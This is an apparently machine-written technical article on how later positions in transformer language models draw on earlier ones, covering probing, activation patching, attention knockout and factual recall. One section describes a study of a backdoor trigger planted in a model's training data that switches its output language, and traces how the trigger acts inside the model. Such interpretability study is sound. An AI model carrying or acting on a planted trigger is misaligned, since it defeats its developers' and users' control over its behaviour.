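# Evidence from attention knockout and probing on what later positions in a language model take from earlier ones

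## What a later position can read from an earlier one

A transformer language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a long series of intermediate values, which a reader of the output doesn't see. The model stores a large part of these values, and an operation called attention uses them when the model processes later tokens. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, want to know what attention retrieves from the stored values. They block attention between chosen places in a text, swap internal values between runs, and train small classifiers to detect earlier results in later activity. These experiments provide evidence about how much of an earlier computation, beyond the token it produced, affects what the model writes next.

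The architecture settles part of the answer before any experiment. Each token occupies a position, one place in the sequence, and at each position the model starts from a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers that stands for the token there. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace it but computes an update and adds it on, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ as

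$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $m$ is the output of the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time, and $a$ is the output of attention, the only component that carries information from one position to another.

Attention runs in parallel units called heads. To write out one head, let $r$ be the reading position, where the model is computing an update, and $c$ a source position from which it may draw. The head multiplies the vector at $r$ by a learned matrix to get a query, and the vector at each $c$ by two others to get a key and a value:

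$$q_r = x_r^{\ell-1}W_Q, \qquad k_c = x_c^{\ell-1}W_K, \qquad v_c = x_c^{\ell-1}W_V$$

$$A_{rc} = \operatorname{softmax}_{c \le r}\!\left(\frac{q_r \cdot k_c}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_r = \sum_{c \le r} A_{rc}\, v_c\, W_O$$

The dot product measures how well a query and a key match, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. ($d_h$ is the length of a key, and the formula leaves out normalisation and the encoding of word order.) The head's output is a weighted average of the values, which the matrix $W_O$ maps back into the residual stream at $r$. The condition $c \le r$ is the causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

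Because of the mask, later text cannot change a key or value that the model has already computed, so software stores them for reuse. *Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the key-value cache as the stored keys and values of all past tokens at every layer, which let the model compute only a new token's own keys and values and attend to the rest from memory. Apart from the text itself, the cache holds everything that a later position can get from an earlier one.

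In the formulas for $q$, $k$ and $v$, every vector on the right-hand side has the superscript $\ell-1$. At layer 10, the reading position therefore gets keys and values computed from the source's vector as it entered layer 10. It gets nothing from the source's layers 10 and above, although during generation the model has already computed them. Suppose a useful result first appears at the source in layer 20 of a 30-layer model. Attention can read it from layer 21 on, so the reading position can use it in layers 21 to 30 but not in layer 5, even if it was needed there. Going through a third position does not help, because each hop also takes at least one layer.

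Later positions cannot read the last layer's output through attention, because no attention layer comes after it to compute keys or values from that output. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, describe two channels between positions. Attention carries information only upward through the layers, so information can return to the lower layers only through the chosen token, which becomes the next input.

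Transformers don't let a lower layer read the top layer's output from earlier positions, even when that output is already in memory, because this makes training faster, as the blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers*. A training text is complete from the start, so the hardware can compute layer 1 at all positions at once, then layer 2 at all positions, and so on. If layer 1 at the second word needed the top layer's output at the first word, the hardware would have to finish the first word before starting the second, and the second before starting the third.

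The restriction measurably hurts performance. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) had already proposed letting each position draw on past representations from any layer. Tirosh and colleagues trained tiny two-layer models to track the result of a series of permutations of five items, a task in which every step depends on the one before. An ordinary transformer, even with eight times the basic training, solved series of up to 6 steps and performed at chance from 12 steps on. A model of the same depth that also received the previous position's output distribution as an input solved every length it was trained on, up to 16. Theory predicts that this task is hard for a network of fixed depth, so the restriction may matter much less for ordinary prose, though Tirosh and colleagues also report gains for language models of up to a billion parameters.

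### What "beyond the output token" means

Suppose a model is generating the last word of "Fido is a dog". At the position of "a", it uses that token and what attention brings over from "Fido" and "is" to compute a column of vectors $x^0, x^1, \ldots, x^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. It uses $x^L$ to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and picks "dog". That word then becomes the input at the next position, where every later position can read it.

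Beyond its output token, the position of "a" contributes whatever effect its keys and values have on later output once the words "a" and "dog" are accounted for. The first layer's keys and values come from $x^0$, which represents the word "a" before the model has taken in any context, so results that depend on context can enter the cache only from the second layer up. What the last layer adds at "a" can affect later output only through the choice of "dog". In a prompt, it has no effect at all. If a user wrote "Fido is a robot", the model still computed a prediction at "a", but the user's word replaced the model's.

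The model's internal state at a position can hold far more information than the visible token. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, and a predictable one like "dog" carries much less. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3-4B has a residual vector of 2,560 numbers, or 5 kilobytes, at each of its 34 layers, and caches 136 kilobytes of keys and values per token. *Beyond tokens* (2026) notes that the single sampled token leaves out information including the alternatives to it, their relative probabilities and the model's uncertainty.

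*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 for one hidden vector, a gap of some 2,700-fold, but these figures measure capacity rather than the information held. After reading 100 tokens, a model with fixed weights can be in no more different states than there are texts of 100 tokens, so its whole cache holds at most about 1,560 bits of information, however many megabytes it fills. The cache could be recomputed from the text at any time, so the question is what information the computation uses, not what information exists. Qasim and colleagues tested this recomputation in six models by discarding the cache and recomputing everything at each step. Each model produced the same 30 tokens as it did with the cache when it always took its most probable token.

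The cache stores results the model has already computed. A later position that needs an intermediate result can read it from the earlier position where the model computed it, or it can read the original words and repeat the steps in its own layers. Both routes may lead to the same answer, and nobody can tell from the text alone which one the model used.

### Readable, transferred, used

People discussing these experiments often confuse three claims about a piece of information at a position, and most of the disputes that follow depend on the differences between those claims.

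Information is *readable* at a position if someone can decode it from the vectors there. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors while the model stays fixed. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*. Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, needs no training. It takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the mapping that the model normally applies to its last layer, producing a ranking of tokens. Geva and colleagues use it to inspect middle-layer vectors at a subject's name. It detects only information already in the form that the output step uses, so a vector may still hold information when the tokens are meaningless.

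Information at a position is *transferred* if attention brought it there from another position. A probe alone cannot establish this. Suppose a text mentions Lyon, and a probe detects "France" at a later position. Attention may have copied "France" from the position where the model first computed it, or it may have copied only "Lyon", and the layers at the later position then computed "France" again. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to intervene on attention between the positions, for instance with attention knockout, which blocks chosen reading positions from attending to chosen source positions.

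Information is *used* if changing it changes the output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise anyone who has found a decodable variable to remove or alter it and see whether the later computation changes as expected. The standard way to alter it is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), one runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one vector with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the saved vector carried information about the landmark that the answer depends on. Both prompts are English sentences about a building's location, so the swap preserves those shared features, whereas setting the vector to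 zero would destroy them too.

Patching a vector from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not tests whether the vector is enough to restore the answer. Patching in the other direction tests whether the right answer depends on that vector. The two tests can give different results, because if either of two components can produce the right answer alone, patching only one of them in the second test changes nothing. Both results apply only to the difference between the two prompts that the experimenter picked.

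*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) shows that a word can reach a later position and be readable there without determining the model's answer. The prompts assign a word to a first key (say, "apple") and another word to a second key ("banana"), put filler text after each, and then ask for the value of the first key. With 256 tokens of filler, the small model Qwen2.5-3B often gave a wrong word from the candidate list. On those failed trials, a linear probe on the last layer's vector at the answering position recovered the right word 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. The word must have reached that position through attention, because the question does not contain it and only attention carries information between positions.

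"Not used" is a weaker claim here than it looks. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes an imaginary model that always ranks the same answer first, while its score for the runner-up reveals the correct one exactly. A probe would be right wherever this model was wrong, even though the information had reached the output scores. Karim and colleagues' probe result shows only that the top-ranked word did not reflect the stored value, which may well have changed the scores of lower-ranked words.

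A position can also affect a model's answer when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects in images, probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer vectors, but patching those vectors flipped the model's answer. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a position does not matter.

### Holding the text still

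Patching a vector at an earlier position and observing a later one comes close to measuring what information the later position receives besides the output token. But if the patch changes a word the model writes in between, later output may differ only because the text differs. Researchers can avoid this by keeping every visible token the same and changing only the internal state at the earlier positions. Any difference in later output must then have come through the cache.

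Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 64 layers. They had the model process a prewritten first exchange between user and model while they added a vector associated with a concept, such as love or bread, to layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector, so that its effects remained only in the cache, and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. When the prompt also contained a document on how cached states can carry such information, the probability of "yes" was 39.9 per cent after an injection and 0.8 per cent without one. Without the document, the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2 per cent.

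The words were the same with and without the injection, so the jump to 39.9 per cent came from the cached hidden states alone. The jump nearly disappeared under the plainer prompt, so how much these states matter depends heavily on what comes after them. However, the injected vector pushes the states away from anything the model would have computed on that text unaided. The experiment therefore shows that later positions can use information in earlier hidden states, but it doesn't measure how much they do so in ordinary computation.

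## Attention knockout and what it can miss

Attention knockout stops a later position from reading some of the cached states, without changing those states. If the model's answer then becomes less probable, the blocked connection apparently contributed to the answer. Geva and colleagues proposed the method in their study of factual recall, and other researchers have since applied it to models that process images and sound. The usual conclusion that the model uses the connection depends on several assumptions, each of which fails in some known case.

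### Blocking an edge

Researchers call the link from a reading position $r$ to a source position $c$ an attention edge. The causal mask already blocks every edge to a later position by adding minus infinity to its score before the softmax, and since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, that position gets no weight. Knockout adds more entries of the same kind. Let $R$ be the chosen reading positions, $S$ the chosen sources and $W$ a window of neighbouring layers. The weights in head $h$ of layer $\ell$ become

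$$A_{rc}^{\ell,h} = \operatorname{softmax}_{c}\!\left(\frac{q_r \cdot k_c}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{rc}^{\ell}\right), \qquad M_{rc}^{\ell} = -\infty \ \text{ for } r \in R,\ c \in S,\ \ell \in W$$

The same mask applies to every head in the layer. The model's parameters and all other mask entries stay as they were.

The experimenter runs the model normally and records the probability $p$ of its answer, then runs it on the same text with the extra mask and records the new probability $p'$ of that same answer. The result is the relative change $(p' - p)/p$, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 is a drop of 60 per cent. Repeating the measurement as the window moves up through the layers gives a curve of this change against depth.

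Geva and colleagues used windows of 9 layers in a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and 5 layers in the 28-layer GPT-J. When they varied the width from 1 to 21 layers, the damage appeared at similar depths but grew with the width. In GPT-2, blocking attention to the words that express the relation (such as "is owned by") no longer made a significant difference when the window was a single layer, perhaps because the model processes those words over several layers. A wide window is more likely to detect a dependence but locates it less precisely, and the sizes of drops from studies with different windows are not comparable.

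### The other weights grow

Suppose one head gives three earlier positions the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Blocking the first edge leaves 0.3 and 0.1, which the softmax scales up to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they add to one. Knockout removes one source but also multiplies the weights of the others by 2.5. In general the factor is $1/(1-w)$, where $w$ is the weight of the blocked edge. It is about 1.05 when $w$ is 0.05 and 10 when $w$ is 0.9.

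Other ways of removing a source treat the weights differently. If, for simplicity, the three values are the single numbers 10, 2 and −4, the head's normal output is $0.6 \cdot 10 + 0.3 \cdot 2 + 0.1 \cdot (-4) = 6.2$.

| Change at the first position | Weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 6.2 |
| Block the edge (knockout) | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Set the value to zero | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 |
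| Set both key and value to zero | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Patch in a value of −5 from another prompt | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −2.8 |

The row with both key and value at zero assumes raw scores of about 1.79, 1.10 and 0, whose exponentials are 6, 3 and 1. A key of zeros produces a score of 0, not minus infinity, so the emptied position still receives a fifth of the weight but contributes nothing. Geva and colleagues say that zeroing the values has effectively the same blocking effect as knockout. This is right for the source's own content, but the two methods differ in how they affect what the head takes from other positions.

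*How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, deliberately rescales the remaining weights, on the grounds that this changes where a head attends but not how much. The weights still sum to one, but the size of the output can still change. In the example, it falls from 6.2 to 0.5 because the remaining values are smaller and partly cancel.

Causal tracing, an older method, is a form of activation patching. The experimenter corrupts the input, for instance by adding noise to a name, then restores one original vector. According to Geva and colleagues, causal tracing finds where information is located, while knockout finds where it moves. The kind of corruption can matter a great deal. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model switch from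 English to French. Restoring one vector at layer 3 recovered 1 per cent of the effect when they corrupted the trigger with random noise, and 47 per cent when they replaced it with common English words.

### From a drop in probability to a claim about use

The argument from knockout is short: blocking the edge makes the answer less probable, so the model uses that edge to fetch information from the source. Anyone who reads the size of the drop as the size of the dependence assumes that

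- the reading position had not already collected the information in layers below the window;
- no other position passes on the same information;
- the rest of the model does not make up for the loss;
- the damage comes from losing the source's content, not from disturbing the head;
- the prompts in the sample represent how the model normally works.

Early reading, relays and compensation all make an edge look less important than it is, and can reduce the drop to zero. A disturbed head or a sample of only correct answers can make an edge look more important than it is.

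### Routes around the block

If the final position reads a name at layer 10, blocking its attention to the name at layers 15 to 20 comes too late. Geva and colleagues call this information leakage and give it as their reason for blocking several layers at once, but the final position can still read the name at any layer below the blocked ones. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which studies how to compress a text into a few vectors, uses three schedules on the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B: it blocks each layer alone, all layers from the bottom up to layer $k$, or all layers from $k$ to the top. The last schedule is the most useful against leakage. If it does no harm, the model has already taken the necessary information from the source before layer $k$.

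Kulumba and colleagues ran a similar series on their trigger, three Latin words (nine tokens) that the developers of the 32-layer model Gaperon-8B had planted in its training data. They zeroed the cached keys and values at the trigger's positions, rather than masking edges, and measured how strongly the final scores favoured French over English tokens. Zeroing one layer at a time identified layers 0 and 17, counting from 0, as critical. When they zeroed a block of layers starting at layer 0, the output stayed English regardless of the block's size. Zeroing only the late layers had no effect, but the preference for French weakened gradually as they extended that block down to layer 17.

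A researcher who blocked attention to the trigger only in the late layers would wrongly conclude that the model ignored it, although the trigger succeeds 98.9 per cent of the time. By those layers, the last position already held the trigger's signal. Patching showed that attention heads moved the signal there in layers 3 to 7, and corrupting the last position at a single later layer removed about 95 per cent of the effect. A series of knockouts can show where the last position stops reading from the trigger. It is less informative about earlier layers, because blocking attention across more layers also disturbs more of the model.

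Blocking the direct edge between two positions at every layer stops information from moving along that edge, but not from passing through another position. In the prompt "Ana lives in Lyon. Her home city is", for example, the full stop might copy information from "Lyon" at layer 6, and the final position might copy it from the full stop at layer 20. Blocking attention from the final position to "Lyon" at all layers would then have no effect, even though the answer depends entirely on "Lyon", because the model never used that edge. Blocking attention from the full stop to "Lyon" at layer 6 would ruin the answer, as would blocking attention from the final position to the full stop at layer 20. Blocking attention from the full stop to "Lyon" at layer 10 would have no effect, because the information has already been copied.

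*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports a knockout experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that processes an image as a long run of tokens in the same sequence as the text. The experiment blocked the answering position from attending to the question at all 36 text layers, on 250 yes/no items. When the question followed the image, this lowered accuracy from 58.8 to 53.2 per cent, while blocking a random span of the same length lowered it by only 0.8 points. The paper explains that the question's content could still reach the answering position in two steps, because the punctuation and the answer instruction after the question still attended to it. The 5.6-point drop therefore measures what direct reading adds to whatever arrives through such relays, and it is more than half of the model's original margin over chance.

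When the question came before the image, blocking the question made no difference and blocking the image lowered the score by 9.6 points. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the position of the question controls what the model computes its answer from. That conclusion is too strong, given their own caveat about relays. Image tokens that come after the question can attend to it, and the paper shows that doing so changes their vectors. Blocking the image may therefore also have blocked information about the question that the image tokens were relaying.

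Some audio models seem to pass much of their information through relays. *Direct or Mediated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that take a recording followed by a written prompt. Blocking attention from the answer to the audio consistently harmed transcription, but it did comparatively little harm when the models answered questions about the recording. For those questions, blocking attention from the prompt to the audio or from the answer to the prompt did more harm. The relevant information apparently collects in the words of the prompt first and passes from there to the answer. The answer-to-prompt block is weaker evidence for this than the prompt-to-audio block, because it also hides the question.

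To keep information from reaching the answer through intermediate positions, researchers usually block the source from every later position. *Back to the Question* (2026), which studies how irrelevant images mislead vision-language models, blocks those images from all positions after the last image, within a band of layers. Because the images are misleading, a successful block corrects wrong answers instead of spoiling right ones. If the block has an effect, at least one later position takes information from the source in that band, but the result doesn't identify which one. Information that intermediate positions picked up below the band also remains available. To map the route, a researcher has to block each step separately.

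### Compensation by the rest of the model

Later layers can also make up for a loss without further access to the source. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways. For the direct effect, they applied the model's output mapping to the layer's update alone and measured how much it raised the answer's logit (its score before the final softmax). For the total effect, they replaced the layer's update with updates from 15 other prompts, let the later layers recompute, and measured the change in the same logit.

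Removing a layer's output may also break later layers that rely on it, so the total effect should be at least as large as the direct one. McGrath and colleagues found that it was smaller for most prompts and layers. In one example, after they replaced the attention output of layer 18, the attention at layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the top answer's score, reduced it less. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, though the compensation was only partial on average. They replaced whole layers rather than single edges, but blocking an edge also changes the attention output that later layers receive, so there is no reason to expect knockout to avoid this compensation.

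The compensation can be large. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten attention heads in GPT-2 XL lost precision through quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54, so about two thirds of the loss didn't reach the output. No component was set to zero in this experiment, so compensation can also occur when components are only degraded.

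*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the idea that dormant backups switch on after damage. It argues that some heads already oppose the answer in the undamaged model, and that their opposition is coupled to the heads that promote the answer. Removing the promoting heads therefore weakens the opposition too, which looks like repair. Under either explanation, the drop understates what the removed part contributed.

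To find real backups, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main heads and then searches for other heads whose removal now matters more than before. The backups did not show up when it removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the search results depend on which heads are missing, not only on how badly the model performs. An equivalent knockout test would block two routes separately and then together. If blocking both does much more damage than the sum of the two single blocks, each route can compensate for the loss of the other. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and a third route may compensate for the loss of both, so an unsuccessful search can't rule out a backup.

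### Damage that does not come from lost content

During training, attention heads can always attend to ordinary earlier words, so knockout creates a condition the model was not trained on. If the blocked edge carried most of a head's attention weight, the remaining weights are scaled up, and the head's output becomes a mixture of inputs that normally contribute little. Later layers may process that output badly regardless of what information the blocked position contained.

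The risk is greatest at the start of the text, because many heads put a large share of their weight on the first position whatever token is there, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Progressive Cramming* found a sink that took 20 to 60 per cent of the attention in some middle layers. Blocking a sink that takes 60 per cent multiplies all other weights by 2.5. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position usually lowered the answer's probability, whatever token was there. When they left that position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject's name shrank from 60 to 40 per cent, although the drops still peaked at similar depths. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) takes the same precaution by blocking every token except the first and the current one.

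The trigger study may include a case of such damage. Kulumba and colleagues disrupted the switch to French by zeroing the trigger's cache entries at layer 17, but zeroing that layer's entire attention output did not reduce the trigger's effect enough to confirm the layer's role. If removing the whole output does less harm than removing part of it, some of the harm may come from distorting what remains.

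Control blocks help separate the two kinds of damage. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) points out that knockout changes the computation and not the input, so a fair comparison has to block other kinds of edges in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) tests whether certain heads connect an item to its associated cultural identity. Its control blocks the edge between the item and an unassociated identity. A good control should also match the attention weight of the edge being tested. Blocking a random span that gets 1 per cent of the attention barely disturbs a head, so finding no effect there does not show that blocking a heavily weighted span is harmless in itself.

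Even with matched controls, the damage may not be specific to the task. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, removed single heads from GPT-2 small while it copied word sequences. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for a random head. But in the larger of two runs, removing the important heads did not hurt copying significantly more than it hurt an unrelated arithmetic task ($p = 0.274$), so these heads may matter for almost anything the model does.

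The choice of prompts can also inflate a drop. Geva and colleagues tested only queries that the model answered correctly, about 1,200 for each model. Zhang and colleagues likewise concentrate on examples that their models solve reliably, because the effect of a block is hard to interpret when the original answer was wrong. The results then describe how a model succeeds and may not apply to its failures. To see how this selection can inflate a drop, suppose a model guesses on yes/no questions and a researcher keeps the half it got right. Any disturbance that amounts to guessing again will cut accuracy in this sample from 100 to 50 per cent, though the model has lost no information.

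A control block on the same prompts would reveal the problem, since it would produce a similar fall. Abhinandan and colleagues avoided it by choosing their 250 items without regard to the model's answers. As a result, the starting accuracy was only 58.8 per cent, which leaves little room for any block to show an effect.

### What a positive and a null result license

If the drop is much larger than in matched controls, we can conclude that, on these prompts, the reading position's direct access to the source contributes to the answer somewhere in the blocked layers. The drop does not show what information the reading position took from the source, because knockout blocks access to both the source's word and everything the model computed there. Reading the bare word "Lyon" and reading a stored "France" can produce the same drop, and only an experiment that keeps the text fixed can distinguish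 the two.

A null result shows only that the model can do without that edge at those layers while every other path remains open. Even this conclusion requires a measure that could have shown an effect. Huang's model scored 0.0 per cent on arithmetic, so no intervention could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5 per cent on copying, where the right word can lose much of its probability and still rank first. Huang therefore recommends log-probability, which registers changes in both cases.

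A null result is much stronger if blocking the source from all later positions at every layer leaves the answer's probability unchanged. Nothing in the source position's cache can then reach the answer, so the model did not need that cache. The model may still have used it in the normal run and taken the same information from other words once the source was blocked.

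## Attribute extraction in factual recall

Geva and colleagues devised attention knockout for a study of factual recall. In that study, they also tested whether a later position needs only the subject's name or something the model computed at the subject's position. Their prompts look like "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". The prompt doesn't mention Apple, so the model has to produce the answer from its weights, in some layer and at some position.

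They proposed an account in three steps. First, the early layers add many facts about the company to the vector at "Music", the last token of its name. Attention then brings the relation, ownership, to "by", where the model predicts the next token. Finally, in higher layers, attention from "by" to "Music" retrieves the one fact that fits the relation, "Apple", a step they call attribute extraction. If the account is right, "by" uses a result that the model computed at "Music" but did not output as text.

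The queries come from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements. There are 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. Both models are small by today's standards, and several groups have since repeated parts of the work on newer models.

### Facts gather at the end of the name

The causal mask prevents the model from using the later words "is owned by" when it processes "Music". The computation at that position can't depend on whether the prompt will be about an owner, a founder or a product, so any preparation there has to cover many possible questions.

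Geva and colleagues projected the vector there onto the vocabulary to see what it contains, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They counted a token as related to the subject if it also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject, leaving out common words. In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens were related, far more than at other positions. When they used the average of the name's embeddings before any layer had processed them, only 4.1 per cent of the tokens were related in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J.

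"Related" is a loose standard, because subjects averaged more than 1,000 candidate tokens each. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure shows that the vector has moved into the right subject area, but not that it contains a list of true facts.

They then cancelled the updates from ten consecutive layers at the last token of the name and measured the rate again at layer 40 of GPT-2. Cancelling early MLP updates lowered the rate by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent for attention updates. An MLP works on one position at a time, so most of the related words must come from the model's weights rather than from other words in the prompt. For "Beats Music", one part of the MLP update at layer 20 promoted "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS".

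### The relation arrives before the subject

This evidence shows that the facts can be decoded at "Music", but not that the final position, "by", receives them from there. Geva and colleagues tested this with attention knockout. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the answer's probability fell by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. The subject's information arrived at similar depths whether the name came before or after the relation.

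When the final position in GPT-2 could attend to only one token of the name, the prediction usually survived if that token was the last one. Otherwise, the prediction typically lost 50 to 100 per cent of its probability. The final position therefore reads mostly from the name's last token, where the related words are encoded.

The evidence about the relation is weaker, because blocking attention to the first position accounts for part of the drop in probability. In GPT-J, blocking attention to the non-subject tokens around layers 5 to 20 lowered the probability by about 20 per cent when the first position was included, and by less than 5 per cent when it was not. The order in which relation and subject information arrive still seems sound, because the peaks remained. A separate gradient-based analysis is consistent with this. For "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "owned" affected the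 prediction in the first few layers, and its influence then seemed to pass to the final position.

### Picking out one attribute

To test whether attention delivers the attribute itself, Geva and colleagues projected each attention layer's update at the final position onto the vocabulary. They counted an extraction event whenever the top token matched the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, 68.2 per cent of queries had an extraction event in at least one layer. These events occurred in about the same layers where blocking attention to the subject hurt predictions most.

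| Positions that the final position could not attend to | GPT-2: queries with extraction (%) | GPT-J: queries with extraction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| The subject | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| All non-subject tokens | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| All except the subject's last token and the final position itself | 44.4 | 34.8 |

Extraction depends on both the subject and the relation, as the account predicts. But in GPT-2 it still happens in 30.2 per cent of queries when attention to the subject is blocked. Some answers are probably easy to guess from the relation alone, such as a common language after "mother tongue". In other cases, information about the subject may have reached the final position through the words in between.

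Attention was the main way these models extracted the answer, but MLP layers at the final position also produced it as their top token in 31.3 per cent of GPT-2's queries.

### The name or what the model computed there

Two more results bear most directly on whether "by" uses computation from "Music" or only the word. First, at extraction events in GPT-2, the attribute was the top token of the attention update, but its average rank in the subject's own vector was 999.5 in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The model was therefore not about to write "Apple" at "Music", so the final position took something other than the leading prediction there, and the visible text could not have conveyed it.

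An average rank can be misleading, though. If the attribute ranked near the bottom in only 2 per cent of cases and near the top in all others, the average would still be about 1,000. The rank also depends on vocabulary projection, which Geva and colleagues describe as only an approximation, especially in early layers. A low rank therefore doesn't show whether the vector contains the fact.

The other result, from patching, is the stronger evidence. In this experiment, the subject's vectors from layer 0, 1, 5, 10 or 20 replaced the current ones in the attention computation of all later layers. The prompt stayed the same and the final position could still attend to the name, but it could only read an early stage of the name's processing. This should have made no difference if the name alone were enough, but the extraction rate fell by up to 50 per cent. Patching the non-subject tokens in the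 same way had a weaker effect.

The heads may fail on early vectors because high layers never receive them in training and the format is unfamiliar. This is a real problem for layer 0. The extraction rate was 0.05 when the non-subject positions supplied their raw embeddings and 0.59 after a single layer of processing, a jump more likely to reflect an unreadable format than missing facts. But an unfamiliar format should reduce extraction about equally for the subject and the other tokens, and beyond the first layer the subject was affected more. This difference is good evidence that later positions use several layers of processing done at the subject, though it concerns extraction events and not directly the probability of the answer.

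The weights of the attention heads suggest another way for the model to do without that earlier work. Geva and colleagues calculated which words a head would promote if it read only a bare token $t$:

$$G_{ta} = e_t\, W_V W_O\, e_a^{\top}$$

Here $e_t$ and $e_a$ are the embeddings of the token and of a possible answer $a$. For 30.2 per cent of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its ten highest-scoring words for some token of the name. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 links "iPod" to "Apple". It could in principle supply the fact from the word "iPod" without using the MLP layers at that position.

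This probably happens for some facts, but it can't be the usual mechanism. Most extraction events showed no such mapping, and the formula describes a head reading raw embeddings, whereas a head in layer 37 reads a vector that 36 layers have changed. The patching result also counts against it, because heads that needed only the name should work about as well with early vectors as with late ones. The fact may well be stored partly in the MLP layers, which prepare a vector, and partly in the head, which turns that vector into a particular word.

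### Selecting an answer or adding up votes

The third step as Geva and colleagues describe it resembles a database query, in which the relation selects one entry from the subject's facts. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found something less tidy when they looked at individual heads. They used 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, mainly with the model Pythia-2.8B. For each head they calculated how much each source position contributed to a candidate answer's logit. In simplified form, leaving out normalisation, source $c$ contributes this much to the logit of answer $a$ at the reading position $r$:

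$$A_{rc}\, v_c\, W_O\, u_a$$

The vector $u_a$ is the part of the model's output mapping that scores token $a$. A head is a subject head if the name contributes more than ten times as much as the relation words, a relation head if the relation words contribute more than ten times as much as the name, and a mixed head otherwise.

Subject heads often promote attributes of the subject regardless of the relation in the prompt. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Relation heads and the MLP layers at the final position promote many countries at once, regardless of the subject. The right answer gets the highest logit because it is the only word that both groups promote. Suppose that, for "The Colosseum is in the country of", subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy"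 then has 4 and the others have 2. The real model's ranking, with Italy first, Albania second and Rome third, looks like the result of such a sum.

A layer's attention update is the sum of the outputs of all its heads, so "Apple" can rank first in an extraction event even if no single head selected it. The same kind of addition could explain the jump from an average rank of 999.5 to first place. Chughtai and colleagues did find subject heads that attended more to the name when the prompt called for a matching fact, but only a handful, all concerned with countries. In their model, at least, the relation rarely controls what the heads read from the subject.

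Subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the answer's logit, relation heads 24, mixed heads 27 and MLP layers 30, excluding several components that lowered it. More than half of the score thus came from components that hardly depend on which subject the prompt names. Relation heads raise Spain along with Italy, and only the subject's contribution separates the two, so these shares do not show that the subject matters less than the relation. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution to the output raised the loss (a measure of how little probability the right token gets) by 17 per cent for sports and 250 per cent for countries. Removing the mixed heads' direct contribution raised it by 346 and 375 per cent. The exact shares are uncertain because there were so few prompts.

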